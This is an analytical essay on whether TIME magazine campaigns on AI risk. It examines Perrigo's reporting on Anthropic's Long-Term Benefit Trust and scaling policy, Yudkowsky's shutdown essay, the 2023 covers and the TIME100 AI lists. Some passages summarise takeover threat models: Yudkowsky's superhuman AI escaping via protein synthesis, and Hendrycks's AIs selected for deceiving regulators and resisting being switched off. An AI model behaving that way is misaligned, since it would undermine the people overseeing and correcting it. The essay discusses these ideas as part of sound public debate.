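That gap gives some support to the charge that TIME campaigns on AI risk. So does a line beneath the article's illustration, which said, without attributing the opinion to the report, that the government "must move 'decisively'" against a threat to humanity. Perrigo also cited AI Policy Institute polls in which more than 80% of Americans believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. He did not mention that the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wants binding regulation of AI, a view Colson shared with him two months later for another article.

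The headline attributed the warning to the report, but its phrase "Government-Commissioned" made the opinions of three consultants sound official. Readers had to reach the body of the article to learn that the State Department disclaimed those opinions. There they could also learn who wrote the report, who paid for it and what else the authors were promoting.

Perrigo got the story from people who wanted publicity, but he also used the article to look for sources who would have to avoid it. At the end, he invited AI lab employees with concerns to contact him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

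### Anthropic's governance and the disputed sentence

Anthropic cooperated with Perrigo's reporting on the company that spring. *Inside Anthropic*, a profile he reported from San Francisco, opens with Dario Amodei worrying in 2022 about whether to release Claude, the company's new chatbot. That account could only have come from Amodei or his colleagues.

At the end of May 2024, TIME published a companion article by Perrigo explaining how Anthropic was governed. The previous November, OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, then taken him back five days later under pressure from investors and staff. Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there, and Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not.

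Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. Shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of earnings. Israel acknowledged that, to his knowledge, the public could not sue a board that put earnings ahead of safety, and said the legal form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic had also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. At the time, the Trust elected one of the company's five directors. Perrigo reported that it would elect two from July 2024 and three, a majority, from November.

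Access helped Perrigo here. Israel and Amodei answered his questions on the record, and he could check the timetable against Anthropic's incorporation documents. He also found in those documents that a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion, so he asked whether they could force such a change. Israel said neither company held voting shares.

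Perrigo's article quoted Colson at length. Colson thought that Anthropic had done a good job on its structure, but that no company's internal arrangements were adequate for governing such powerful technology. He called them "extremely illegitimate" for that purpose. Perrigo also disclosed Salesforce's investment.

Directors chosen by the Trust owe the same duties to shareholders as other directors do. Perrigo himself concluded from this that they would in practice face similar incentives to the rest of the board, and he told TIME's readers that the Trust therefore "ultimately has a limited influence on the company". People who follow Anthropic closely have since called the article materially wrong on this point. Some suspect that Anthropic sought the article out to reassure investors, and they fault the company for not correcting a mistake that suited it.

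They are right that the reasoning is faulty. Two directors can owe identical duties and still have very different incentives. A chief executive with a large shareholding gains when the company's value rises, while an outside director may own little stock and can lose the seat if the trustees are unhappy. A duty to shareholders also does not oblige a director of a public benefit corporation to put profit first, as Perrigo had explained earlier in the same article. He also quoted Anthropic's view that most of the board would have "accountability to the Trust as well as to stockholders", which points to the opposite conclusion.

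But he described the Trust's formal power correctly. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a number of directors, and that number grows in stages. The company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the directors.

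Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by 27 October 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited the company with "a unique governance structure" but judged its safety culture still inadequate. Fortune, reporting on the filing that month, said that the Trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's influence is therefore limited in most votes other than those for directors, but Perrigo's argument did not involve the founders' share.

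In a statement published by Anthropic, the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, counts the appointments of Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board among the Trust's work. Kreps runs a data company and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Their appointments show that the Trust uses its power to choose directors, but they don't show how far those directors would oppose the company's management.

The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to test. A weak Trust might reassure investors but would disappoint anyone who wanted outside oversight of the lab, and Anthropic was trying to win over both groups. Perrigo may have drawn a mistaken conclusion from a lawyer's accurate statement about duties. To show more than that, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic had suggested the conclusion, or had noticed the mistake and chosen not to correct it.

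A smaller omission made the Trust look stronger than it was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the article named Jason Matheny among the first trustees without mentioning that he had left months earlier. Perrigo did report that another trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had resigned, citing an email from Christiano. The post described Matheny and Christiano as the Trust's two experts on AI safety, so readers of the article would have thought that the Trust had lost only one of them.

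### The safety pledge and the 2026 cover story

By 2025, Anthropic seems to have been briefing TIME on new models before announcing them. In May of that year, TIME published and then temporarily removed a story about Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had not yet announced. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the story quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on the danger that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The story was timestamped 6:45 a.m. Pacific time but did not return until 9:45, so the post suggested that someone had confused two time zones. This would fit an embargo, under which a journalist gets information early but agrees not to publish it before a set time.

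The exclusive of February 2026 also came from the company. In September 2023, Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to testing how dangerous its models were and holding back any that proved too risky until sufficient protections were in place. A new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. At 3 p.m. in New York that day, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the policy's central pledge. It attributed the news to "company officials" and quoted Kaplan, who said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

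TIME's story included an on-the-record interview with Anthropic's chief scientist, which would not normally accompany an unauthorised leak. The change would soon have come out without TIME, since anyone could compare the new policy with the old one. TIME got a head start on the story and an explanation from Kaplan, and Anthropic benefited from an early account that included its reason for the change.

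TIME's exclusive nevertheless framed the news critically. It led with the broken pledge, though Anthropic would presumably have preferred a headline about another part of the new policy, such as its recommendations for the whole industry, its "Frontier Safety Roadmap" or its system of risk reports with provisions for external review. TIME also wrote in its opening sentence that Anthropic "has cast itself as" the most safety-conscious of the top labs, a phrase that invites doubt.

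But a reporter who interviews Kaplan can learn only the reason Anthropic gives for its decision. To find out whether the company had other reasons, or how its researchers reacted, the reporter would need internal messages or employees willing to speak without permission, as Perrigo had in Kenya. Anthropic had also revised the policy four more times by July, when it published another edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

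A few weeks after the exclusive, TIME published "The War for AI", a cover story on Anthropic by Booth and Perrigo. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth recalled spending three days at the company's headquarters and conducting nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers to learn how Anthropic was using Claude to speed up work on Claude's successors. While he and Perrigo were reporting, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, which Booth said had never happened to an American company. Anthropic evidently kept cooperating with TIME after the exclusive about the pledge, since Booth thanked the company's Danielle Ghiglieri for her "willingness to provide deep access" and for never avoiding hard questions.

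Breaker, a newsletter about the media, accused the cover story of championing Anthropic while drawing attention to OpenAI's links to the Trump administration. It quoted breathless passages such as "Its revenues are a rocket ship" and complained that TIME had not told readers about Booth's background before he joined the magazine. This complaint about disclosure does not by itself show that the reporting was wrong.

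The complaint about tone seems fair for the passages Breaker quoted. But besides Anthropic, the reporters spoke to Defense Department officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations. They also quoted a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given "dictator-style praise to Trump". Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publicise that remark during a dispute with the administration, although it does make the company look principled. Three days among people excited about their work may affect a reporter's tone more easily than the facts in the story.

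TIME also reported on the two rival labs differently. Perrigo's document-based investigations in 2023 were both about OpenAI, and they revealed things the company had not chosen to publicise. The later stories about Anthropic depended heavily on the company's help, and much of their information came from people it had made available. There are more ordinary explanations for this than Salesforce's investment in Anthropic, though a suspicious reader will think of it. OpenAI was the obvious subject in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and a reporter needs leaks less when a company answers questions.

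Anthropic sometimes announces news itself rather than through a magazine. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not contradict TIME's February story, because Anthropic had given up a promise to stop under certain conditions but remained free to stop when it chose.

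## The article calling for AI development to be shut down, and whether TIME endorsed it

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for every lab in the world to stop training large models altogether. Anthropic's later pause covered only the release of its own models. TIME published the essay on 29 March 2023, and people who think the magazine campaigns on AI risk are likely to cite it among their first examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky then led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and had worked since 2001 on how to make a highly capable AI do what its makers intend.

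### The case for a shutdown

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter, published the same day, that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky respected the people who signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he would not sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. While the letter discussed AI that could compete with people, he was worried about AI that surpassed them, and thought a lab might create such AI without noticing.

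Yudkowsky's argument begins with how little developers understand the systems they build. He said nobody could tell from a model's weights what it would pursue. He accepted that people might in principle build a machine that cared about them, but no one knew how. He therefore expected a system much more intelligent than its makers to be indifferent to them and to use the matter around it, including human bodies, for its own purposes.

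He covered that big step in about a sentence. Otto Barten, who wants a pause in AI development, explained it with a co-author in TIME that July. They argued that people have driven many animal species to extinction without meaning them harm, by producing food and growing their economies, and that a system far more capable than people might do the same to humanity.

Yudkowsky expected people to lose any struggle with such a system, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also expected it to spread beyond computers before long. Some laboratories make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and he thought the system could use this service to build organisms. He said that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and that DeepMind had no plan.

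He also argued that engineers, who usually learn from their failures, could not do so with superhuman AI because a failure would kill them. Their method would have to work the first time it mattered. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe, even in the modest sense of not killing everyone, could take at least half as long. He based this guess only on the comparison, but it explains why a six-month pause seemed trivial to him.

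If AI systems cause serious but survivable trouble on the way to superhuman ability, their makers can treat it as a warning and learn from it, as other engineers do. Yudkowsky had to assume that such trouble would not come, or that lessons from weaker systems would fail on stronger ones, and he did not defend either assumption at length. Labs have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4. Humanity's survival so far doesn't refute him, because he was writing about AI well beyond human ability and gave no date for it.

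Many researchers, he wrote, already expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would go ahead without them. He therefore wanted governments to step in, and asked for:

- an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years as algorithms improved;
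- the tracking of every GPU sold;
- immediate international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, with force behind them if necessary.

Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all. His proposed cap on the computing power used to train AI would fall over time as training algorithms became more efficient. This would address a problem with fixed limits that Gladstone AI acknowledged a year later in its report for the State Department.

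### A question at the White House

The essay came up at the White House press briefing the next day, 30 March. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, whether the government would regulate AI as the pause letter called for. He then quoted an expert from Yudkowsky's institute as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?"

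Jean-Pierre said several times that the administration had a "comprehensive process" under way. She pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022 on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, but she neither accepted nor rejected the prediction. She also thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter returned to the case of an American journalist detained in Russia, calling it "a little more serious topic".

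TIME gave Yudkowsky enough reach that a reporter, Doocy, read his prediction aloud at the White House within a day of publication. But Doocy attributed it to an expert and did not mention the magazine.

### Air strikes and treaties

Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement drew some of the angriest criticism. If intelligence services found that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

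Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reduced Yudkowsky's position to its headline, and complained that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own proposals might cause. The headline was harsh but had a basis, since he had said he thought an AI catastrophe would be worse than nuclear war, though it made him sound more willing to accept such a war than he was.

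On 30 March, the day after TIME published the essay, Yudkowsky answered people who said he was calling for violence. He wrote that all law depends on force, because the state jails people who break it and may shoot those who try to escape. He argued that an effective treaty may likewise need sanctions or even war behind it. He cited George Orwell's objection to political writers who hide brutal policies in vague language, and said he had stated openly what enforcement could involve so that honest opponents could argue it was not worth it. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and by that distinction his proposal gave no private person permission to attack a lab.

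A day later he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that an alliance should destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought announcing the policy in advance would make war less likely, because no government would then build a data centre thinking the alliance was bluffing.

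Yudkowsky's sentence about air strikes concerns countries that have not signed a treaty. Some of his supporters therefore understated his proposal when they said he only wanted to enforce a treaty as governments enforce treaties on nuclear weapons. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected that treaties do not authorise force against an outsider unless it attacks a member first. Yudkowsky had conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and he called his own idea extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The commenter thought Israel had been right to attack, but pointed out that the strike broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it.

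The commenter has the stronger argument. Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence by distinguishing lawful force from unlawful force, but then chose a precedent that was unlawful. The UN Security Council could in theory authorise a strike on any country. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto one, and they are among the countries that such a policy would most need to restrain.

Other forum commenters worried more about escalation than about law. One wrote that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another answered such worries by pointing out that neither the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria had led to war. Someone replied that Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons. In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China act together against a Russian cluster, which seems almost as dangerous.

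Eliezer Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan to shut down AI development. He called it a last resort and said he expected everyone to die. The essay makes more sense as a statement of what he thought survival would take than as a proposal he hoped would become law.

Yudkowsky made the case again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The title nearly repeats a sentence from his clarification of 31 March 2023. The book's greater length let them explain steps he had rushed in the essay, especially why training a system to behave well does not determine what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They again asked for an international halt.

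### Doubts about the prediction

How reasonable the plan looks depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. A forum commenter said it made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was insane for anyone who put it below 20%. Another critic estimated the risk at about 1% and warned that strict controls could cause hundreds of millions of deaths by delaying treatments for ageing. Someone answered that a 1% risk to eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million deaths, which would justify decades of safety research. That may be true, but a worldwide halt backed by air strikes is a much larger demand than decades of research.

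Yudkowsky did not give a probability of extinction in his TIME essay. Early on, he described extinction as the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI under current conditions, but by the end he wrote that everyone would die. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support that much certainty. Someone replied that nobody demands caveats from technology executives who talk as if people will obviously survive. That complaint about executives is fair, but it doesn't strengthen Yudkowsky's evidence, and the person who made it then agreed that Yudkowsky should have expressed some uncertainty.

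The same objector disliked the most personal passage in the essay. Yudkowsky had quoted an email from his partner about a child called Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and about how fast everything was going. He presented this kind of grief as "the insider conversation". The objector said it came from the partner of one insider, whose views were at the extreme end of the field. Another participant answered that they had felt exactly the same about their own daughter for two years. Two examples don't show how common the feeling was, and TIME's readers had no way of telling.

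*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) questioned the wider alarm of that spring without replying to Yudkowsky in particular. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the AI group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society. They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology rather than the technology itself. Yudkowsky thought superhuman AI "can have no true owner", so they disagree partly about whether anyone could control it. If someone could, a halt enforced by a few powerful governments could make matters worse by giving them even more say over who may build it, but who owns the system matters much less if nobody could control it.

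Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* asked how obvious the coming collapse really was. "Protopia" means a world that gets a little better each year, neither perfect nor ruined. That has been a sensible expectation for most technologies, because people survived the early accidents and improved the designs. Yudkowsky claimed that AI would be different because there would be no second attempt, so past progress cannot settle the question by itself.

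Some people who shared his fears thought the essay would drive away allies. One feared it would alienate anyone who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. To find out how outsiders reacted, a forum member sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts feared it, slowing down drastically made sense. Another favoured safeguards but found the essay overwrought and noticed missing steps in the argument. The forum member acknowledged that four friends are not a fair sample of TIME's readers, but the complaint about missing steps was a good one.

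### How TIME presented the essay

A magazine can do a good deal to promote a view without endorsing it in an editorial or a statement from its editor. It can print the opinion once, keep choosing writers who hold it, or add a headline, picture and author note that make it more persuasive. None of this is endorsement, but a magazine that did enough of it could campaign for the view without ever publishing an editorial.

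TIME ran Yudkowsky's essay in Ideas, its commentary section. TIME says on the section's page that it welcomes outside contributions and that opinions there "do not necessarily reflect the views of TIME editors". Skeptic called the essay an opinion editorial, and Vice and Business Insider attributed its claims to Yudkowsky rather than to TIME.

TIME's author note introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who "is widely regarded as a founder of the field" of aligning artificial general intelligence. This gave readers a reason to listen to him, but TIME left out that he was more pessimistic than most people who work on the problem, which would have been at least as useful to know. Author notes rarely include that sort of warning, and TIME did not judge his argument in this one.

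The headline's "We Need to Shut it All Down" resembles other headlines the section ran in the same weeks, though on its own it reads like an instruction from TIME. TIME's *Site Map » Ideas* lists it near "We Need to Take Climate Injustice to Court" and "Just say NO and Veto Putin From Taking Over U.N. Security Council". A year later the section ran "It's Time to Treat Sugar Like Cigarettes", which few readers would take as TIME's official policy.

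The presentation therefore attributes the demand to Yudkowsky. To make the demand its own, TIME would have had to endorse it separately, and Jacobs's letter about the first TIME100 AI list did not call for a shutdown. That list included Yudkowsky, but also people who run the labs.

### The two covers of 2023

Covers are a harder test of TIME's neutrality than outside essays, because the magazine's own staff choose and design them.

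The cover of TIME's issue of 27 February to 6 March 2023 showed a conversation with ChatGPT. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, Chow and Perrigo had asked the chatbot what it thought of their headline, "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything". Felsenthal, still editor at the time, had commissioned the story to explain why AI had suddenly caught the public's attention. In their newsletter about the story, *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (2023), Chow and Perrigo said they had drawn on their earlier reporting on cryptocurrency and social media. They had asked whether AI companies were learning from those industries' public failures, and whether the excitement would evaporate.

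"We make the argument that this time is different," the reporters wrote, adding that readers should be at least as concerned as they were excited. TIME's news staff, as well as its contributors, have therefore argued on the magazine's cover that people should worry about AI. However, the newsletter does not mention extinction or a halt to AI development. The reporters had interviewed people ranging from poor data labellers in Kenya to chief executives. A comparison with social media suggests concern about companies that grow too fast to behave well.

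The much blunter cover of 12 June 2023 read "The End of Humanity", with the "a" and "i" in "Humanity" glowing, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected hostile reactions from Twitter. One user complained about "tech doomers", and another recalled TIME's cover on the Y2K computer bug. TheWrap thought the cover was mainly meant to attract attention and could look like fearmongering, and said TIME had not replied to its request for comment.

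A few posts from Twitter users whom TheWrap did not name are poor evidence of a public outcry. The accusation of fake news is unfounded, since the cover asked a question and the signatories of the extinction statement had just treated the risk as real. The complaint about fearmongering is more reasonable, because a person passing a newsstand would notice the cover's reference to the end of humanity well before the question about it.

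TIME attached the cover to at least one opinion essay. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) asked readers to imagine a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then control the inbox, then spend money, then plan products. Each step saves effort, and rivals who hold back fall behind. Eventually, autonomous companies run the economy and people cannot take back control.

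Dan Hendrycks based this on natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin thought natural selection would operate wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and spread more or less successfully because of those traits. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions. Companies would keep and copy the systems that gained them the most influence and money, including systems that deceived regulators when they could get away with it. Companies would also keep fewer of the systems that were easy to switch off, because they would come to depend on the others.

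Hendrycks's argument fills a gap that Yudkowsky left, because it gives a reason why AI might act against people's interests without any sudden leap in intelligence. One weakness is that selection favours dangerous traits only if buyers reward them or fail to notice them. Farmers, for example, have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Hendrycks expected competition to make buyers careless, which is plausible for some companies, but laws can change what markets reward. He asked for such laws and for public money for safety research, but not for a shutdown.

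TIME labeled the essay both opinion and a cover story, and placed a picture of the cover in the middle of it. *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023), as the essay was titled in print, had a line beneath the headline that described it as an evolutionary case that humanity was already giving up its dominance. This presentation made it harder to distinguish a contributor's view from the magazine's main story of the week.

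Hendrycks's article also had a disclosure problem. He began by citing, as outside support, the warning about extinction from "a broad coalition of AI experts". TIME's author note said that he directs the Center for AI Safety, but neither he nor the note mentioned that the Center had organised the statement. Readers could learn this only by following the link.

That year TIME also ran an essay headlined "AI Is Not an Arms Race" by Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI. Grace argued against the idea that careful labs have to hurry because a reckless one might otherwise get there first. Like Hendrycks, she favoured restraint. But she also contradicted the headline of TIME's February cover story, which suggests that the magazine had no settled message.

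TIME later chose a less gloomy cover subject, naming the "Architects of AI" its 2025 Person of the Year. Arquitectura Viva's *El momento de la IA* describes one version of the cover as including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Even if TIME was judging only their influence, this would be a strange choice for a magazine campaigning to stop their work.

### What the opinion pages contain

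One can always find a few alarming essays by looking for alarming essays. A fairer way to start is to take a run of Ideas articles without regard to subject. TIME's site map lists the section's headlines in order, and one of its pages covers about May 2024. Only two of that page's 100 headlines mention AI:

- "How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late" urges restraint.
- A headline about asking ChatGPT to answer as James Madison, the fourth US president, neither urges restraint nor argues against it.

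No headline dismisses the risk of extinction. Apart from the two that mention AI, the headlines concern campus protests, Donald Trump, Ozempic, the Indian election and other subjects. At least two essays were therefore about AI, and there may have been others whose headlines didn't mention it. Two articles are too few to show which side TIME favours, but they suggest that AI took up very little of the section. If TIME had been running a determined campaign, it would probably have published more than one call for restraint in a hundred articles.

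Searches for TIME opinion articles about pausing AI or about extinction turn up more. Besides the essays by Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Grace, they include:

- July 2023: "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction", by Barten and his co-author.
- May 2024: the article on how to hit pause, also by Barten.
- A proposal for an international treaty, which the forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* shared with its readers. It argued that research on alignment was progressing more slowly than AI, and that one friendly system would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one.
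- November 2025: Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, which took the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that countries can act together against a threat to everyone's existence.

All seven urge restraint, and none dismisses the danger. But those searches would have missed an essay that mocked the whole idea, so the count does not measure how balanced TIME has been. The results do show that TIME has printed this view repeatedly and that it invited Barten back.

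Yudkowsky's essay is on part 108 of the site map and the May 2024 headlines are on part 119. If each part holds 100 headlines, Ideas published about 1,100 articles in the fourteen months between them. If two in a hundred were about AI, that makes about 22. Five of the essays that urged restraint date from that period, which leaves about 17 whose positions are unknown. Those could change the overall balance of opinion in either direction. This is a crude estimate, but a proper count would take only an afternoon.

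The case for calling this a campaign is strongest for the spring and summer of 2023, when TIME published four essays in about four months by people who feared extinction or loss of control. It tied one of them to its most frightening AI cover. Yudkowsky and Hendrycks both led work at organisations set up to deal with the risk. Hendrycks's essay gives sceptics little space beyond the question of why people couldn't just turn the AI off, which he then answers.

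TIME's defenders can point out that these writers wanted different things. Yudkowsky wanted to stop all large training runs immediately. Supporters of the conditional treaty doubted that a pause was necessary yet, and Hendrycks wanted regulation and research funding. He later wrote an essay for Ideas with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who is not hostile to the industry. The risk of extinction was also news. Altman and hundreds of others signed a statement about it, and an opinion editor who ignored it that week would have been neglecting the job.

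That defence works better against the charge of endorsement than against that of one-sidedness. The contributors disagreed about remedies, but a debate about extinction also needs someone who thinks the fear is mistaken. Neither group of articles includes an essay arguing that, and Perrigo quoted no one of that opinion in his story on the Gladstone report. If a full count of the opinion pages found the same gap, it would be fair to say that TIME's editors prefer contributors who worry about AI, though this would still be far from showing that the editors want AI development shut down.

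## The TIME100 AI lists: how people are chosen and who benefits

TIME published its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI in September 2023 and has made a new one every year since. The first list included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to stop all large training runs, and Sam Altman, whose company was carrying out some of the largest. TIME says it is measuring influence, so a place on the list does not in principle imply approval, but it still brings press releases, dinner invitations and many congratulations.

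### How TIME makes the list

TIME's staff choose the names. For the 2025 list, they reviewed the previous year's main AI stories and asked industry leaders and expert sources for recommendations, according to UVA Darden (2025), the University of Virginia's business school, which had an economist on the list. TIME (2025) said the research took months and that it consulted dozens of experts. The State of AI (2026), a small website about the industry, described much the same process for 2026.

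TIME credits Ayesha Javed as lead editor of the 2026 list, with eight other editors and 17 reporters. One of the eight is Dan Macsai, TIME's chief strategy officer, though there is no evidence that he favoured anyone for business reasons.

Asking industry leaders for names is a sensible way to learn who matters in a technical field, but those leaders also have colleagues, investments and rivals. The State of AI objected that the list therefore partly measures whom the field would like to see recognised. A researcher who had embarrassed the big labs would presumably get few recommendations from them, though the outside experts might make up for that. It is unclear how much weight TIME gives each group.

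Since 2023, TIME has sorted the 100 people on the list into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. That year the leaders all ran companies, held senior jobs in them or invested in them, and the innovators were a mix of start-up founders and artists. The shapers included politicians, campaigners and the labs' policy staff. The thinkers were mostly researchers, from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind to Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the large labs. In 2026 there were 26 leaders, 25 innovators, 25 shapers and 24 thinkers, according to a Chinese report on the list, 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026). The labels are loose, and that year's leaders, for example, included A.G. Sulzberger, who publishes the New York Times, while Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence, was a thinker.

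### Influence, merit and novelty

Sam Jacobs called the 2023 list "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI, in a letter quoted in Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023). This is TIME's best answer to the charge that it flatters the industry, because such a list can include people for changing what others do, whether or not their work deserves praise.

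The critics on the lists support that answer. According to its picture credits (TIME, 2024), the cover of the 2024 list showed Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Google's Sundar Pichai, but also Helen Toner, who had voted to fire Altman when she sat on OpenAI's board, and Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In 2026 the shapers included both Jack Clark of Anthropic and Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence," a view that an industry award would be unlikely to honour.

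Scarlett Johansson, also on the 2024 cover, is an actor who had no part in developing AI. She had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT, and in May 2024 she said that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice because of her complaint, which also got many people thinking about who owns a voice. She therefore made sense as a choice based on influence rather than on merit in AI.

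Elon Musk's absence that year is harder to explain. He had been on the 2023 list as the founder of xAI, which by 2024 was releasing its own models and building one of the world's largest computing clusters, so his influence had, if anything, grown. TIME chose Anthropic's chief executive again that year, as its *Dario Amodei* (2024) shows, so a wish to avoid repeating names doesn't fully explain the omission. Musk returned in 2025, according to Particle.news' *TIME Unveils 2025 TIME100 AI, Naming 100 People Shaping Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and kept his place in 2026 as chief executive of SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. There is no evidence, beyond the omission itself, that TIME left him out because of dislike for him.

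Huang's omission from the 2026 list was surprising. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) called it inexplicable that the list left out Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, but included Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck. Eight months earlier, Huang had been the central figure in a TIME cover story that described Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, with a near-monopoly on advanced AI chips (Deseret News, 2025), and he can't have lost that influence by August.

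TIME's preference for new names is a more likely reason. Only 16 people on the 2025 list had appeared before. It is hard to believe that 84 of the hundred most influential people in any field change within a year, though Particle.news took the figure as a sign of rapid turnover in who holds influence. TIME promised "the best new additions" in its summary of Jacobs's 2026 letter, and 凤凰网 described the people chosen as those who best represented the year's important trends. These are reasonable ways to make a list people will want to read. But a list that leaves out influential people because they appeared the year before is a poor guide to who holds influence, and TIME's defence would be stronger if it said openly that it prefers new names.

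"Influence" also covers very different things. The State of AI compared Hilton with Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chip maker SMIC. Liang's decisions limit which chips China can make, whereas Hilton matters because so many people hear what she says about AI. Both are influential, but comparing them makes Hilton seem to have a kind of power she doesn't.

Huang's absence does count against the charge of flattery. A magazine anxious to please the industry would have found room for him.

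### A count of who is on the lists

The table below puts each person in one group, starting from the job printed beside the name. "Companies and investors" covers anyone who works for, runs or invests in a business that makes or sells AI or the hardware it needs, including safety researchers employed by labs. Officials hold public office or work for a public body. Critics fall into two groups, depending on whether they are mainly known for their concern about catastrophic risk or about harms already under way, such as bias, surveillance, bad working conditions and the unlicensed use of creative work. "Others" covers everyone else, including artists, most academics and the heads of non-profit AI projects.

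The 2023 figures come from the list as printed in the Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper. That version names 99 people. The 2026 column covers only leaders and innovators, so it is comparable to the 2023 column that covers the same two groups.

| | 2023, all four groups | 2023, leaders and innovators | 2026, leaders and innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
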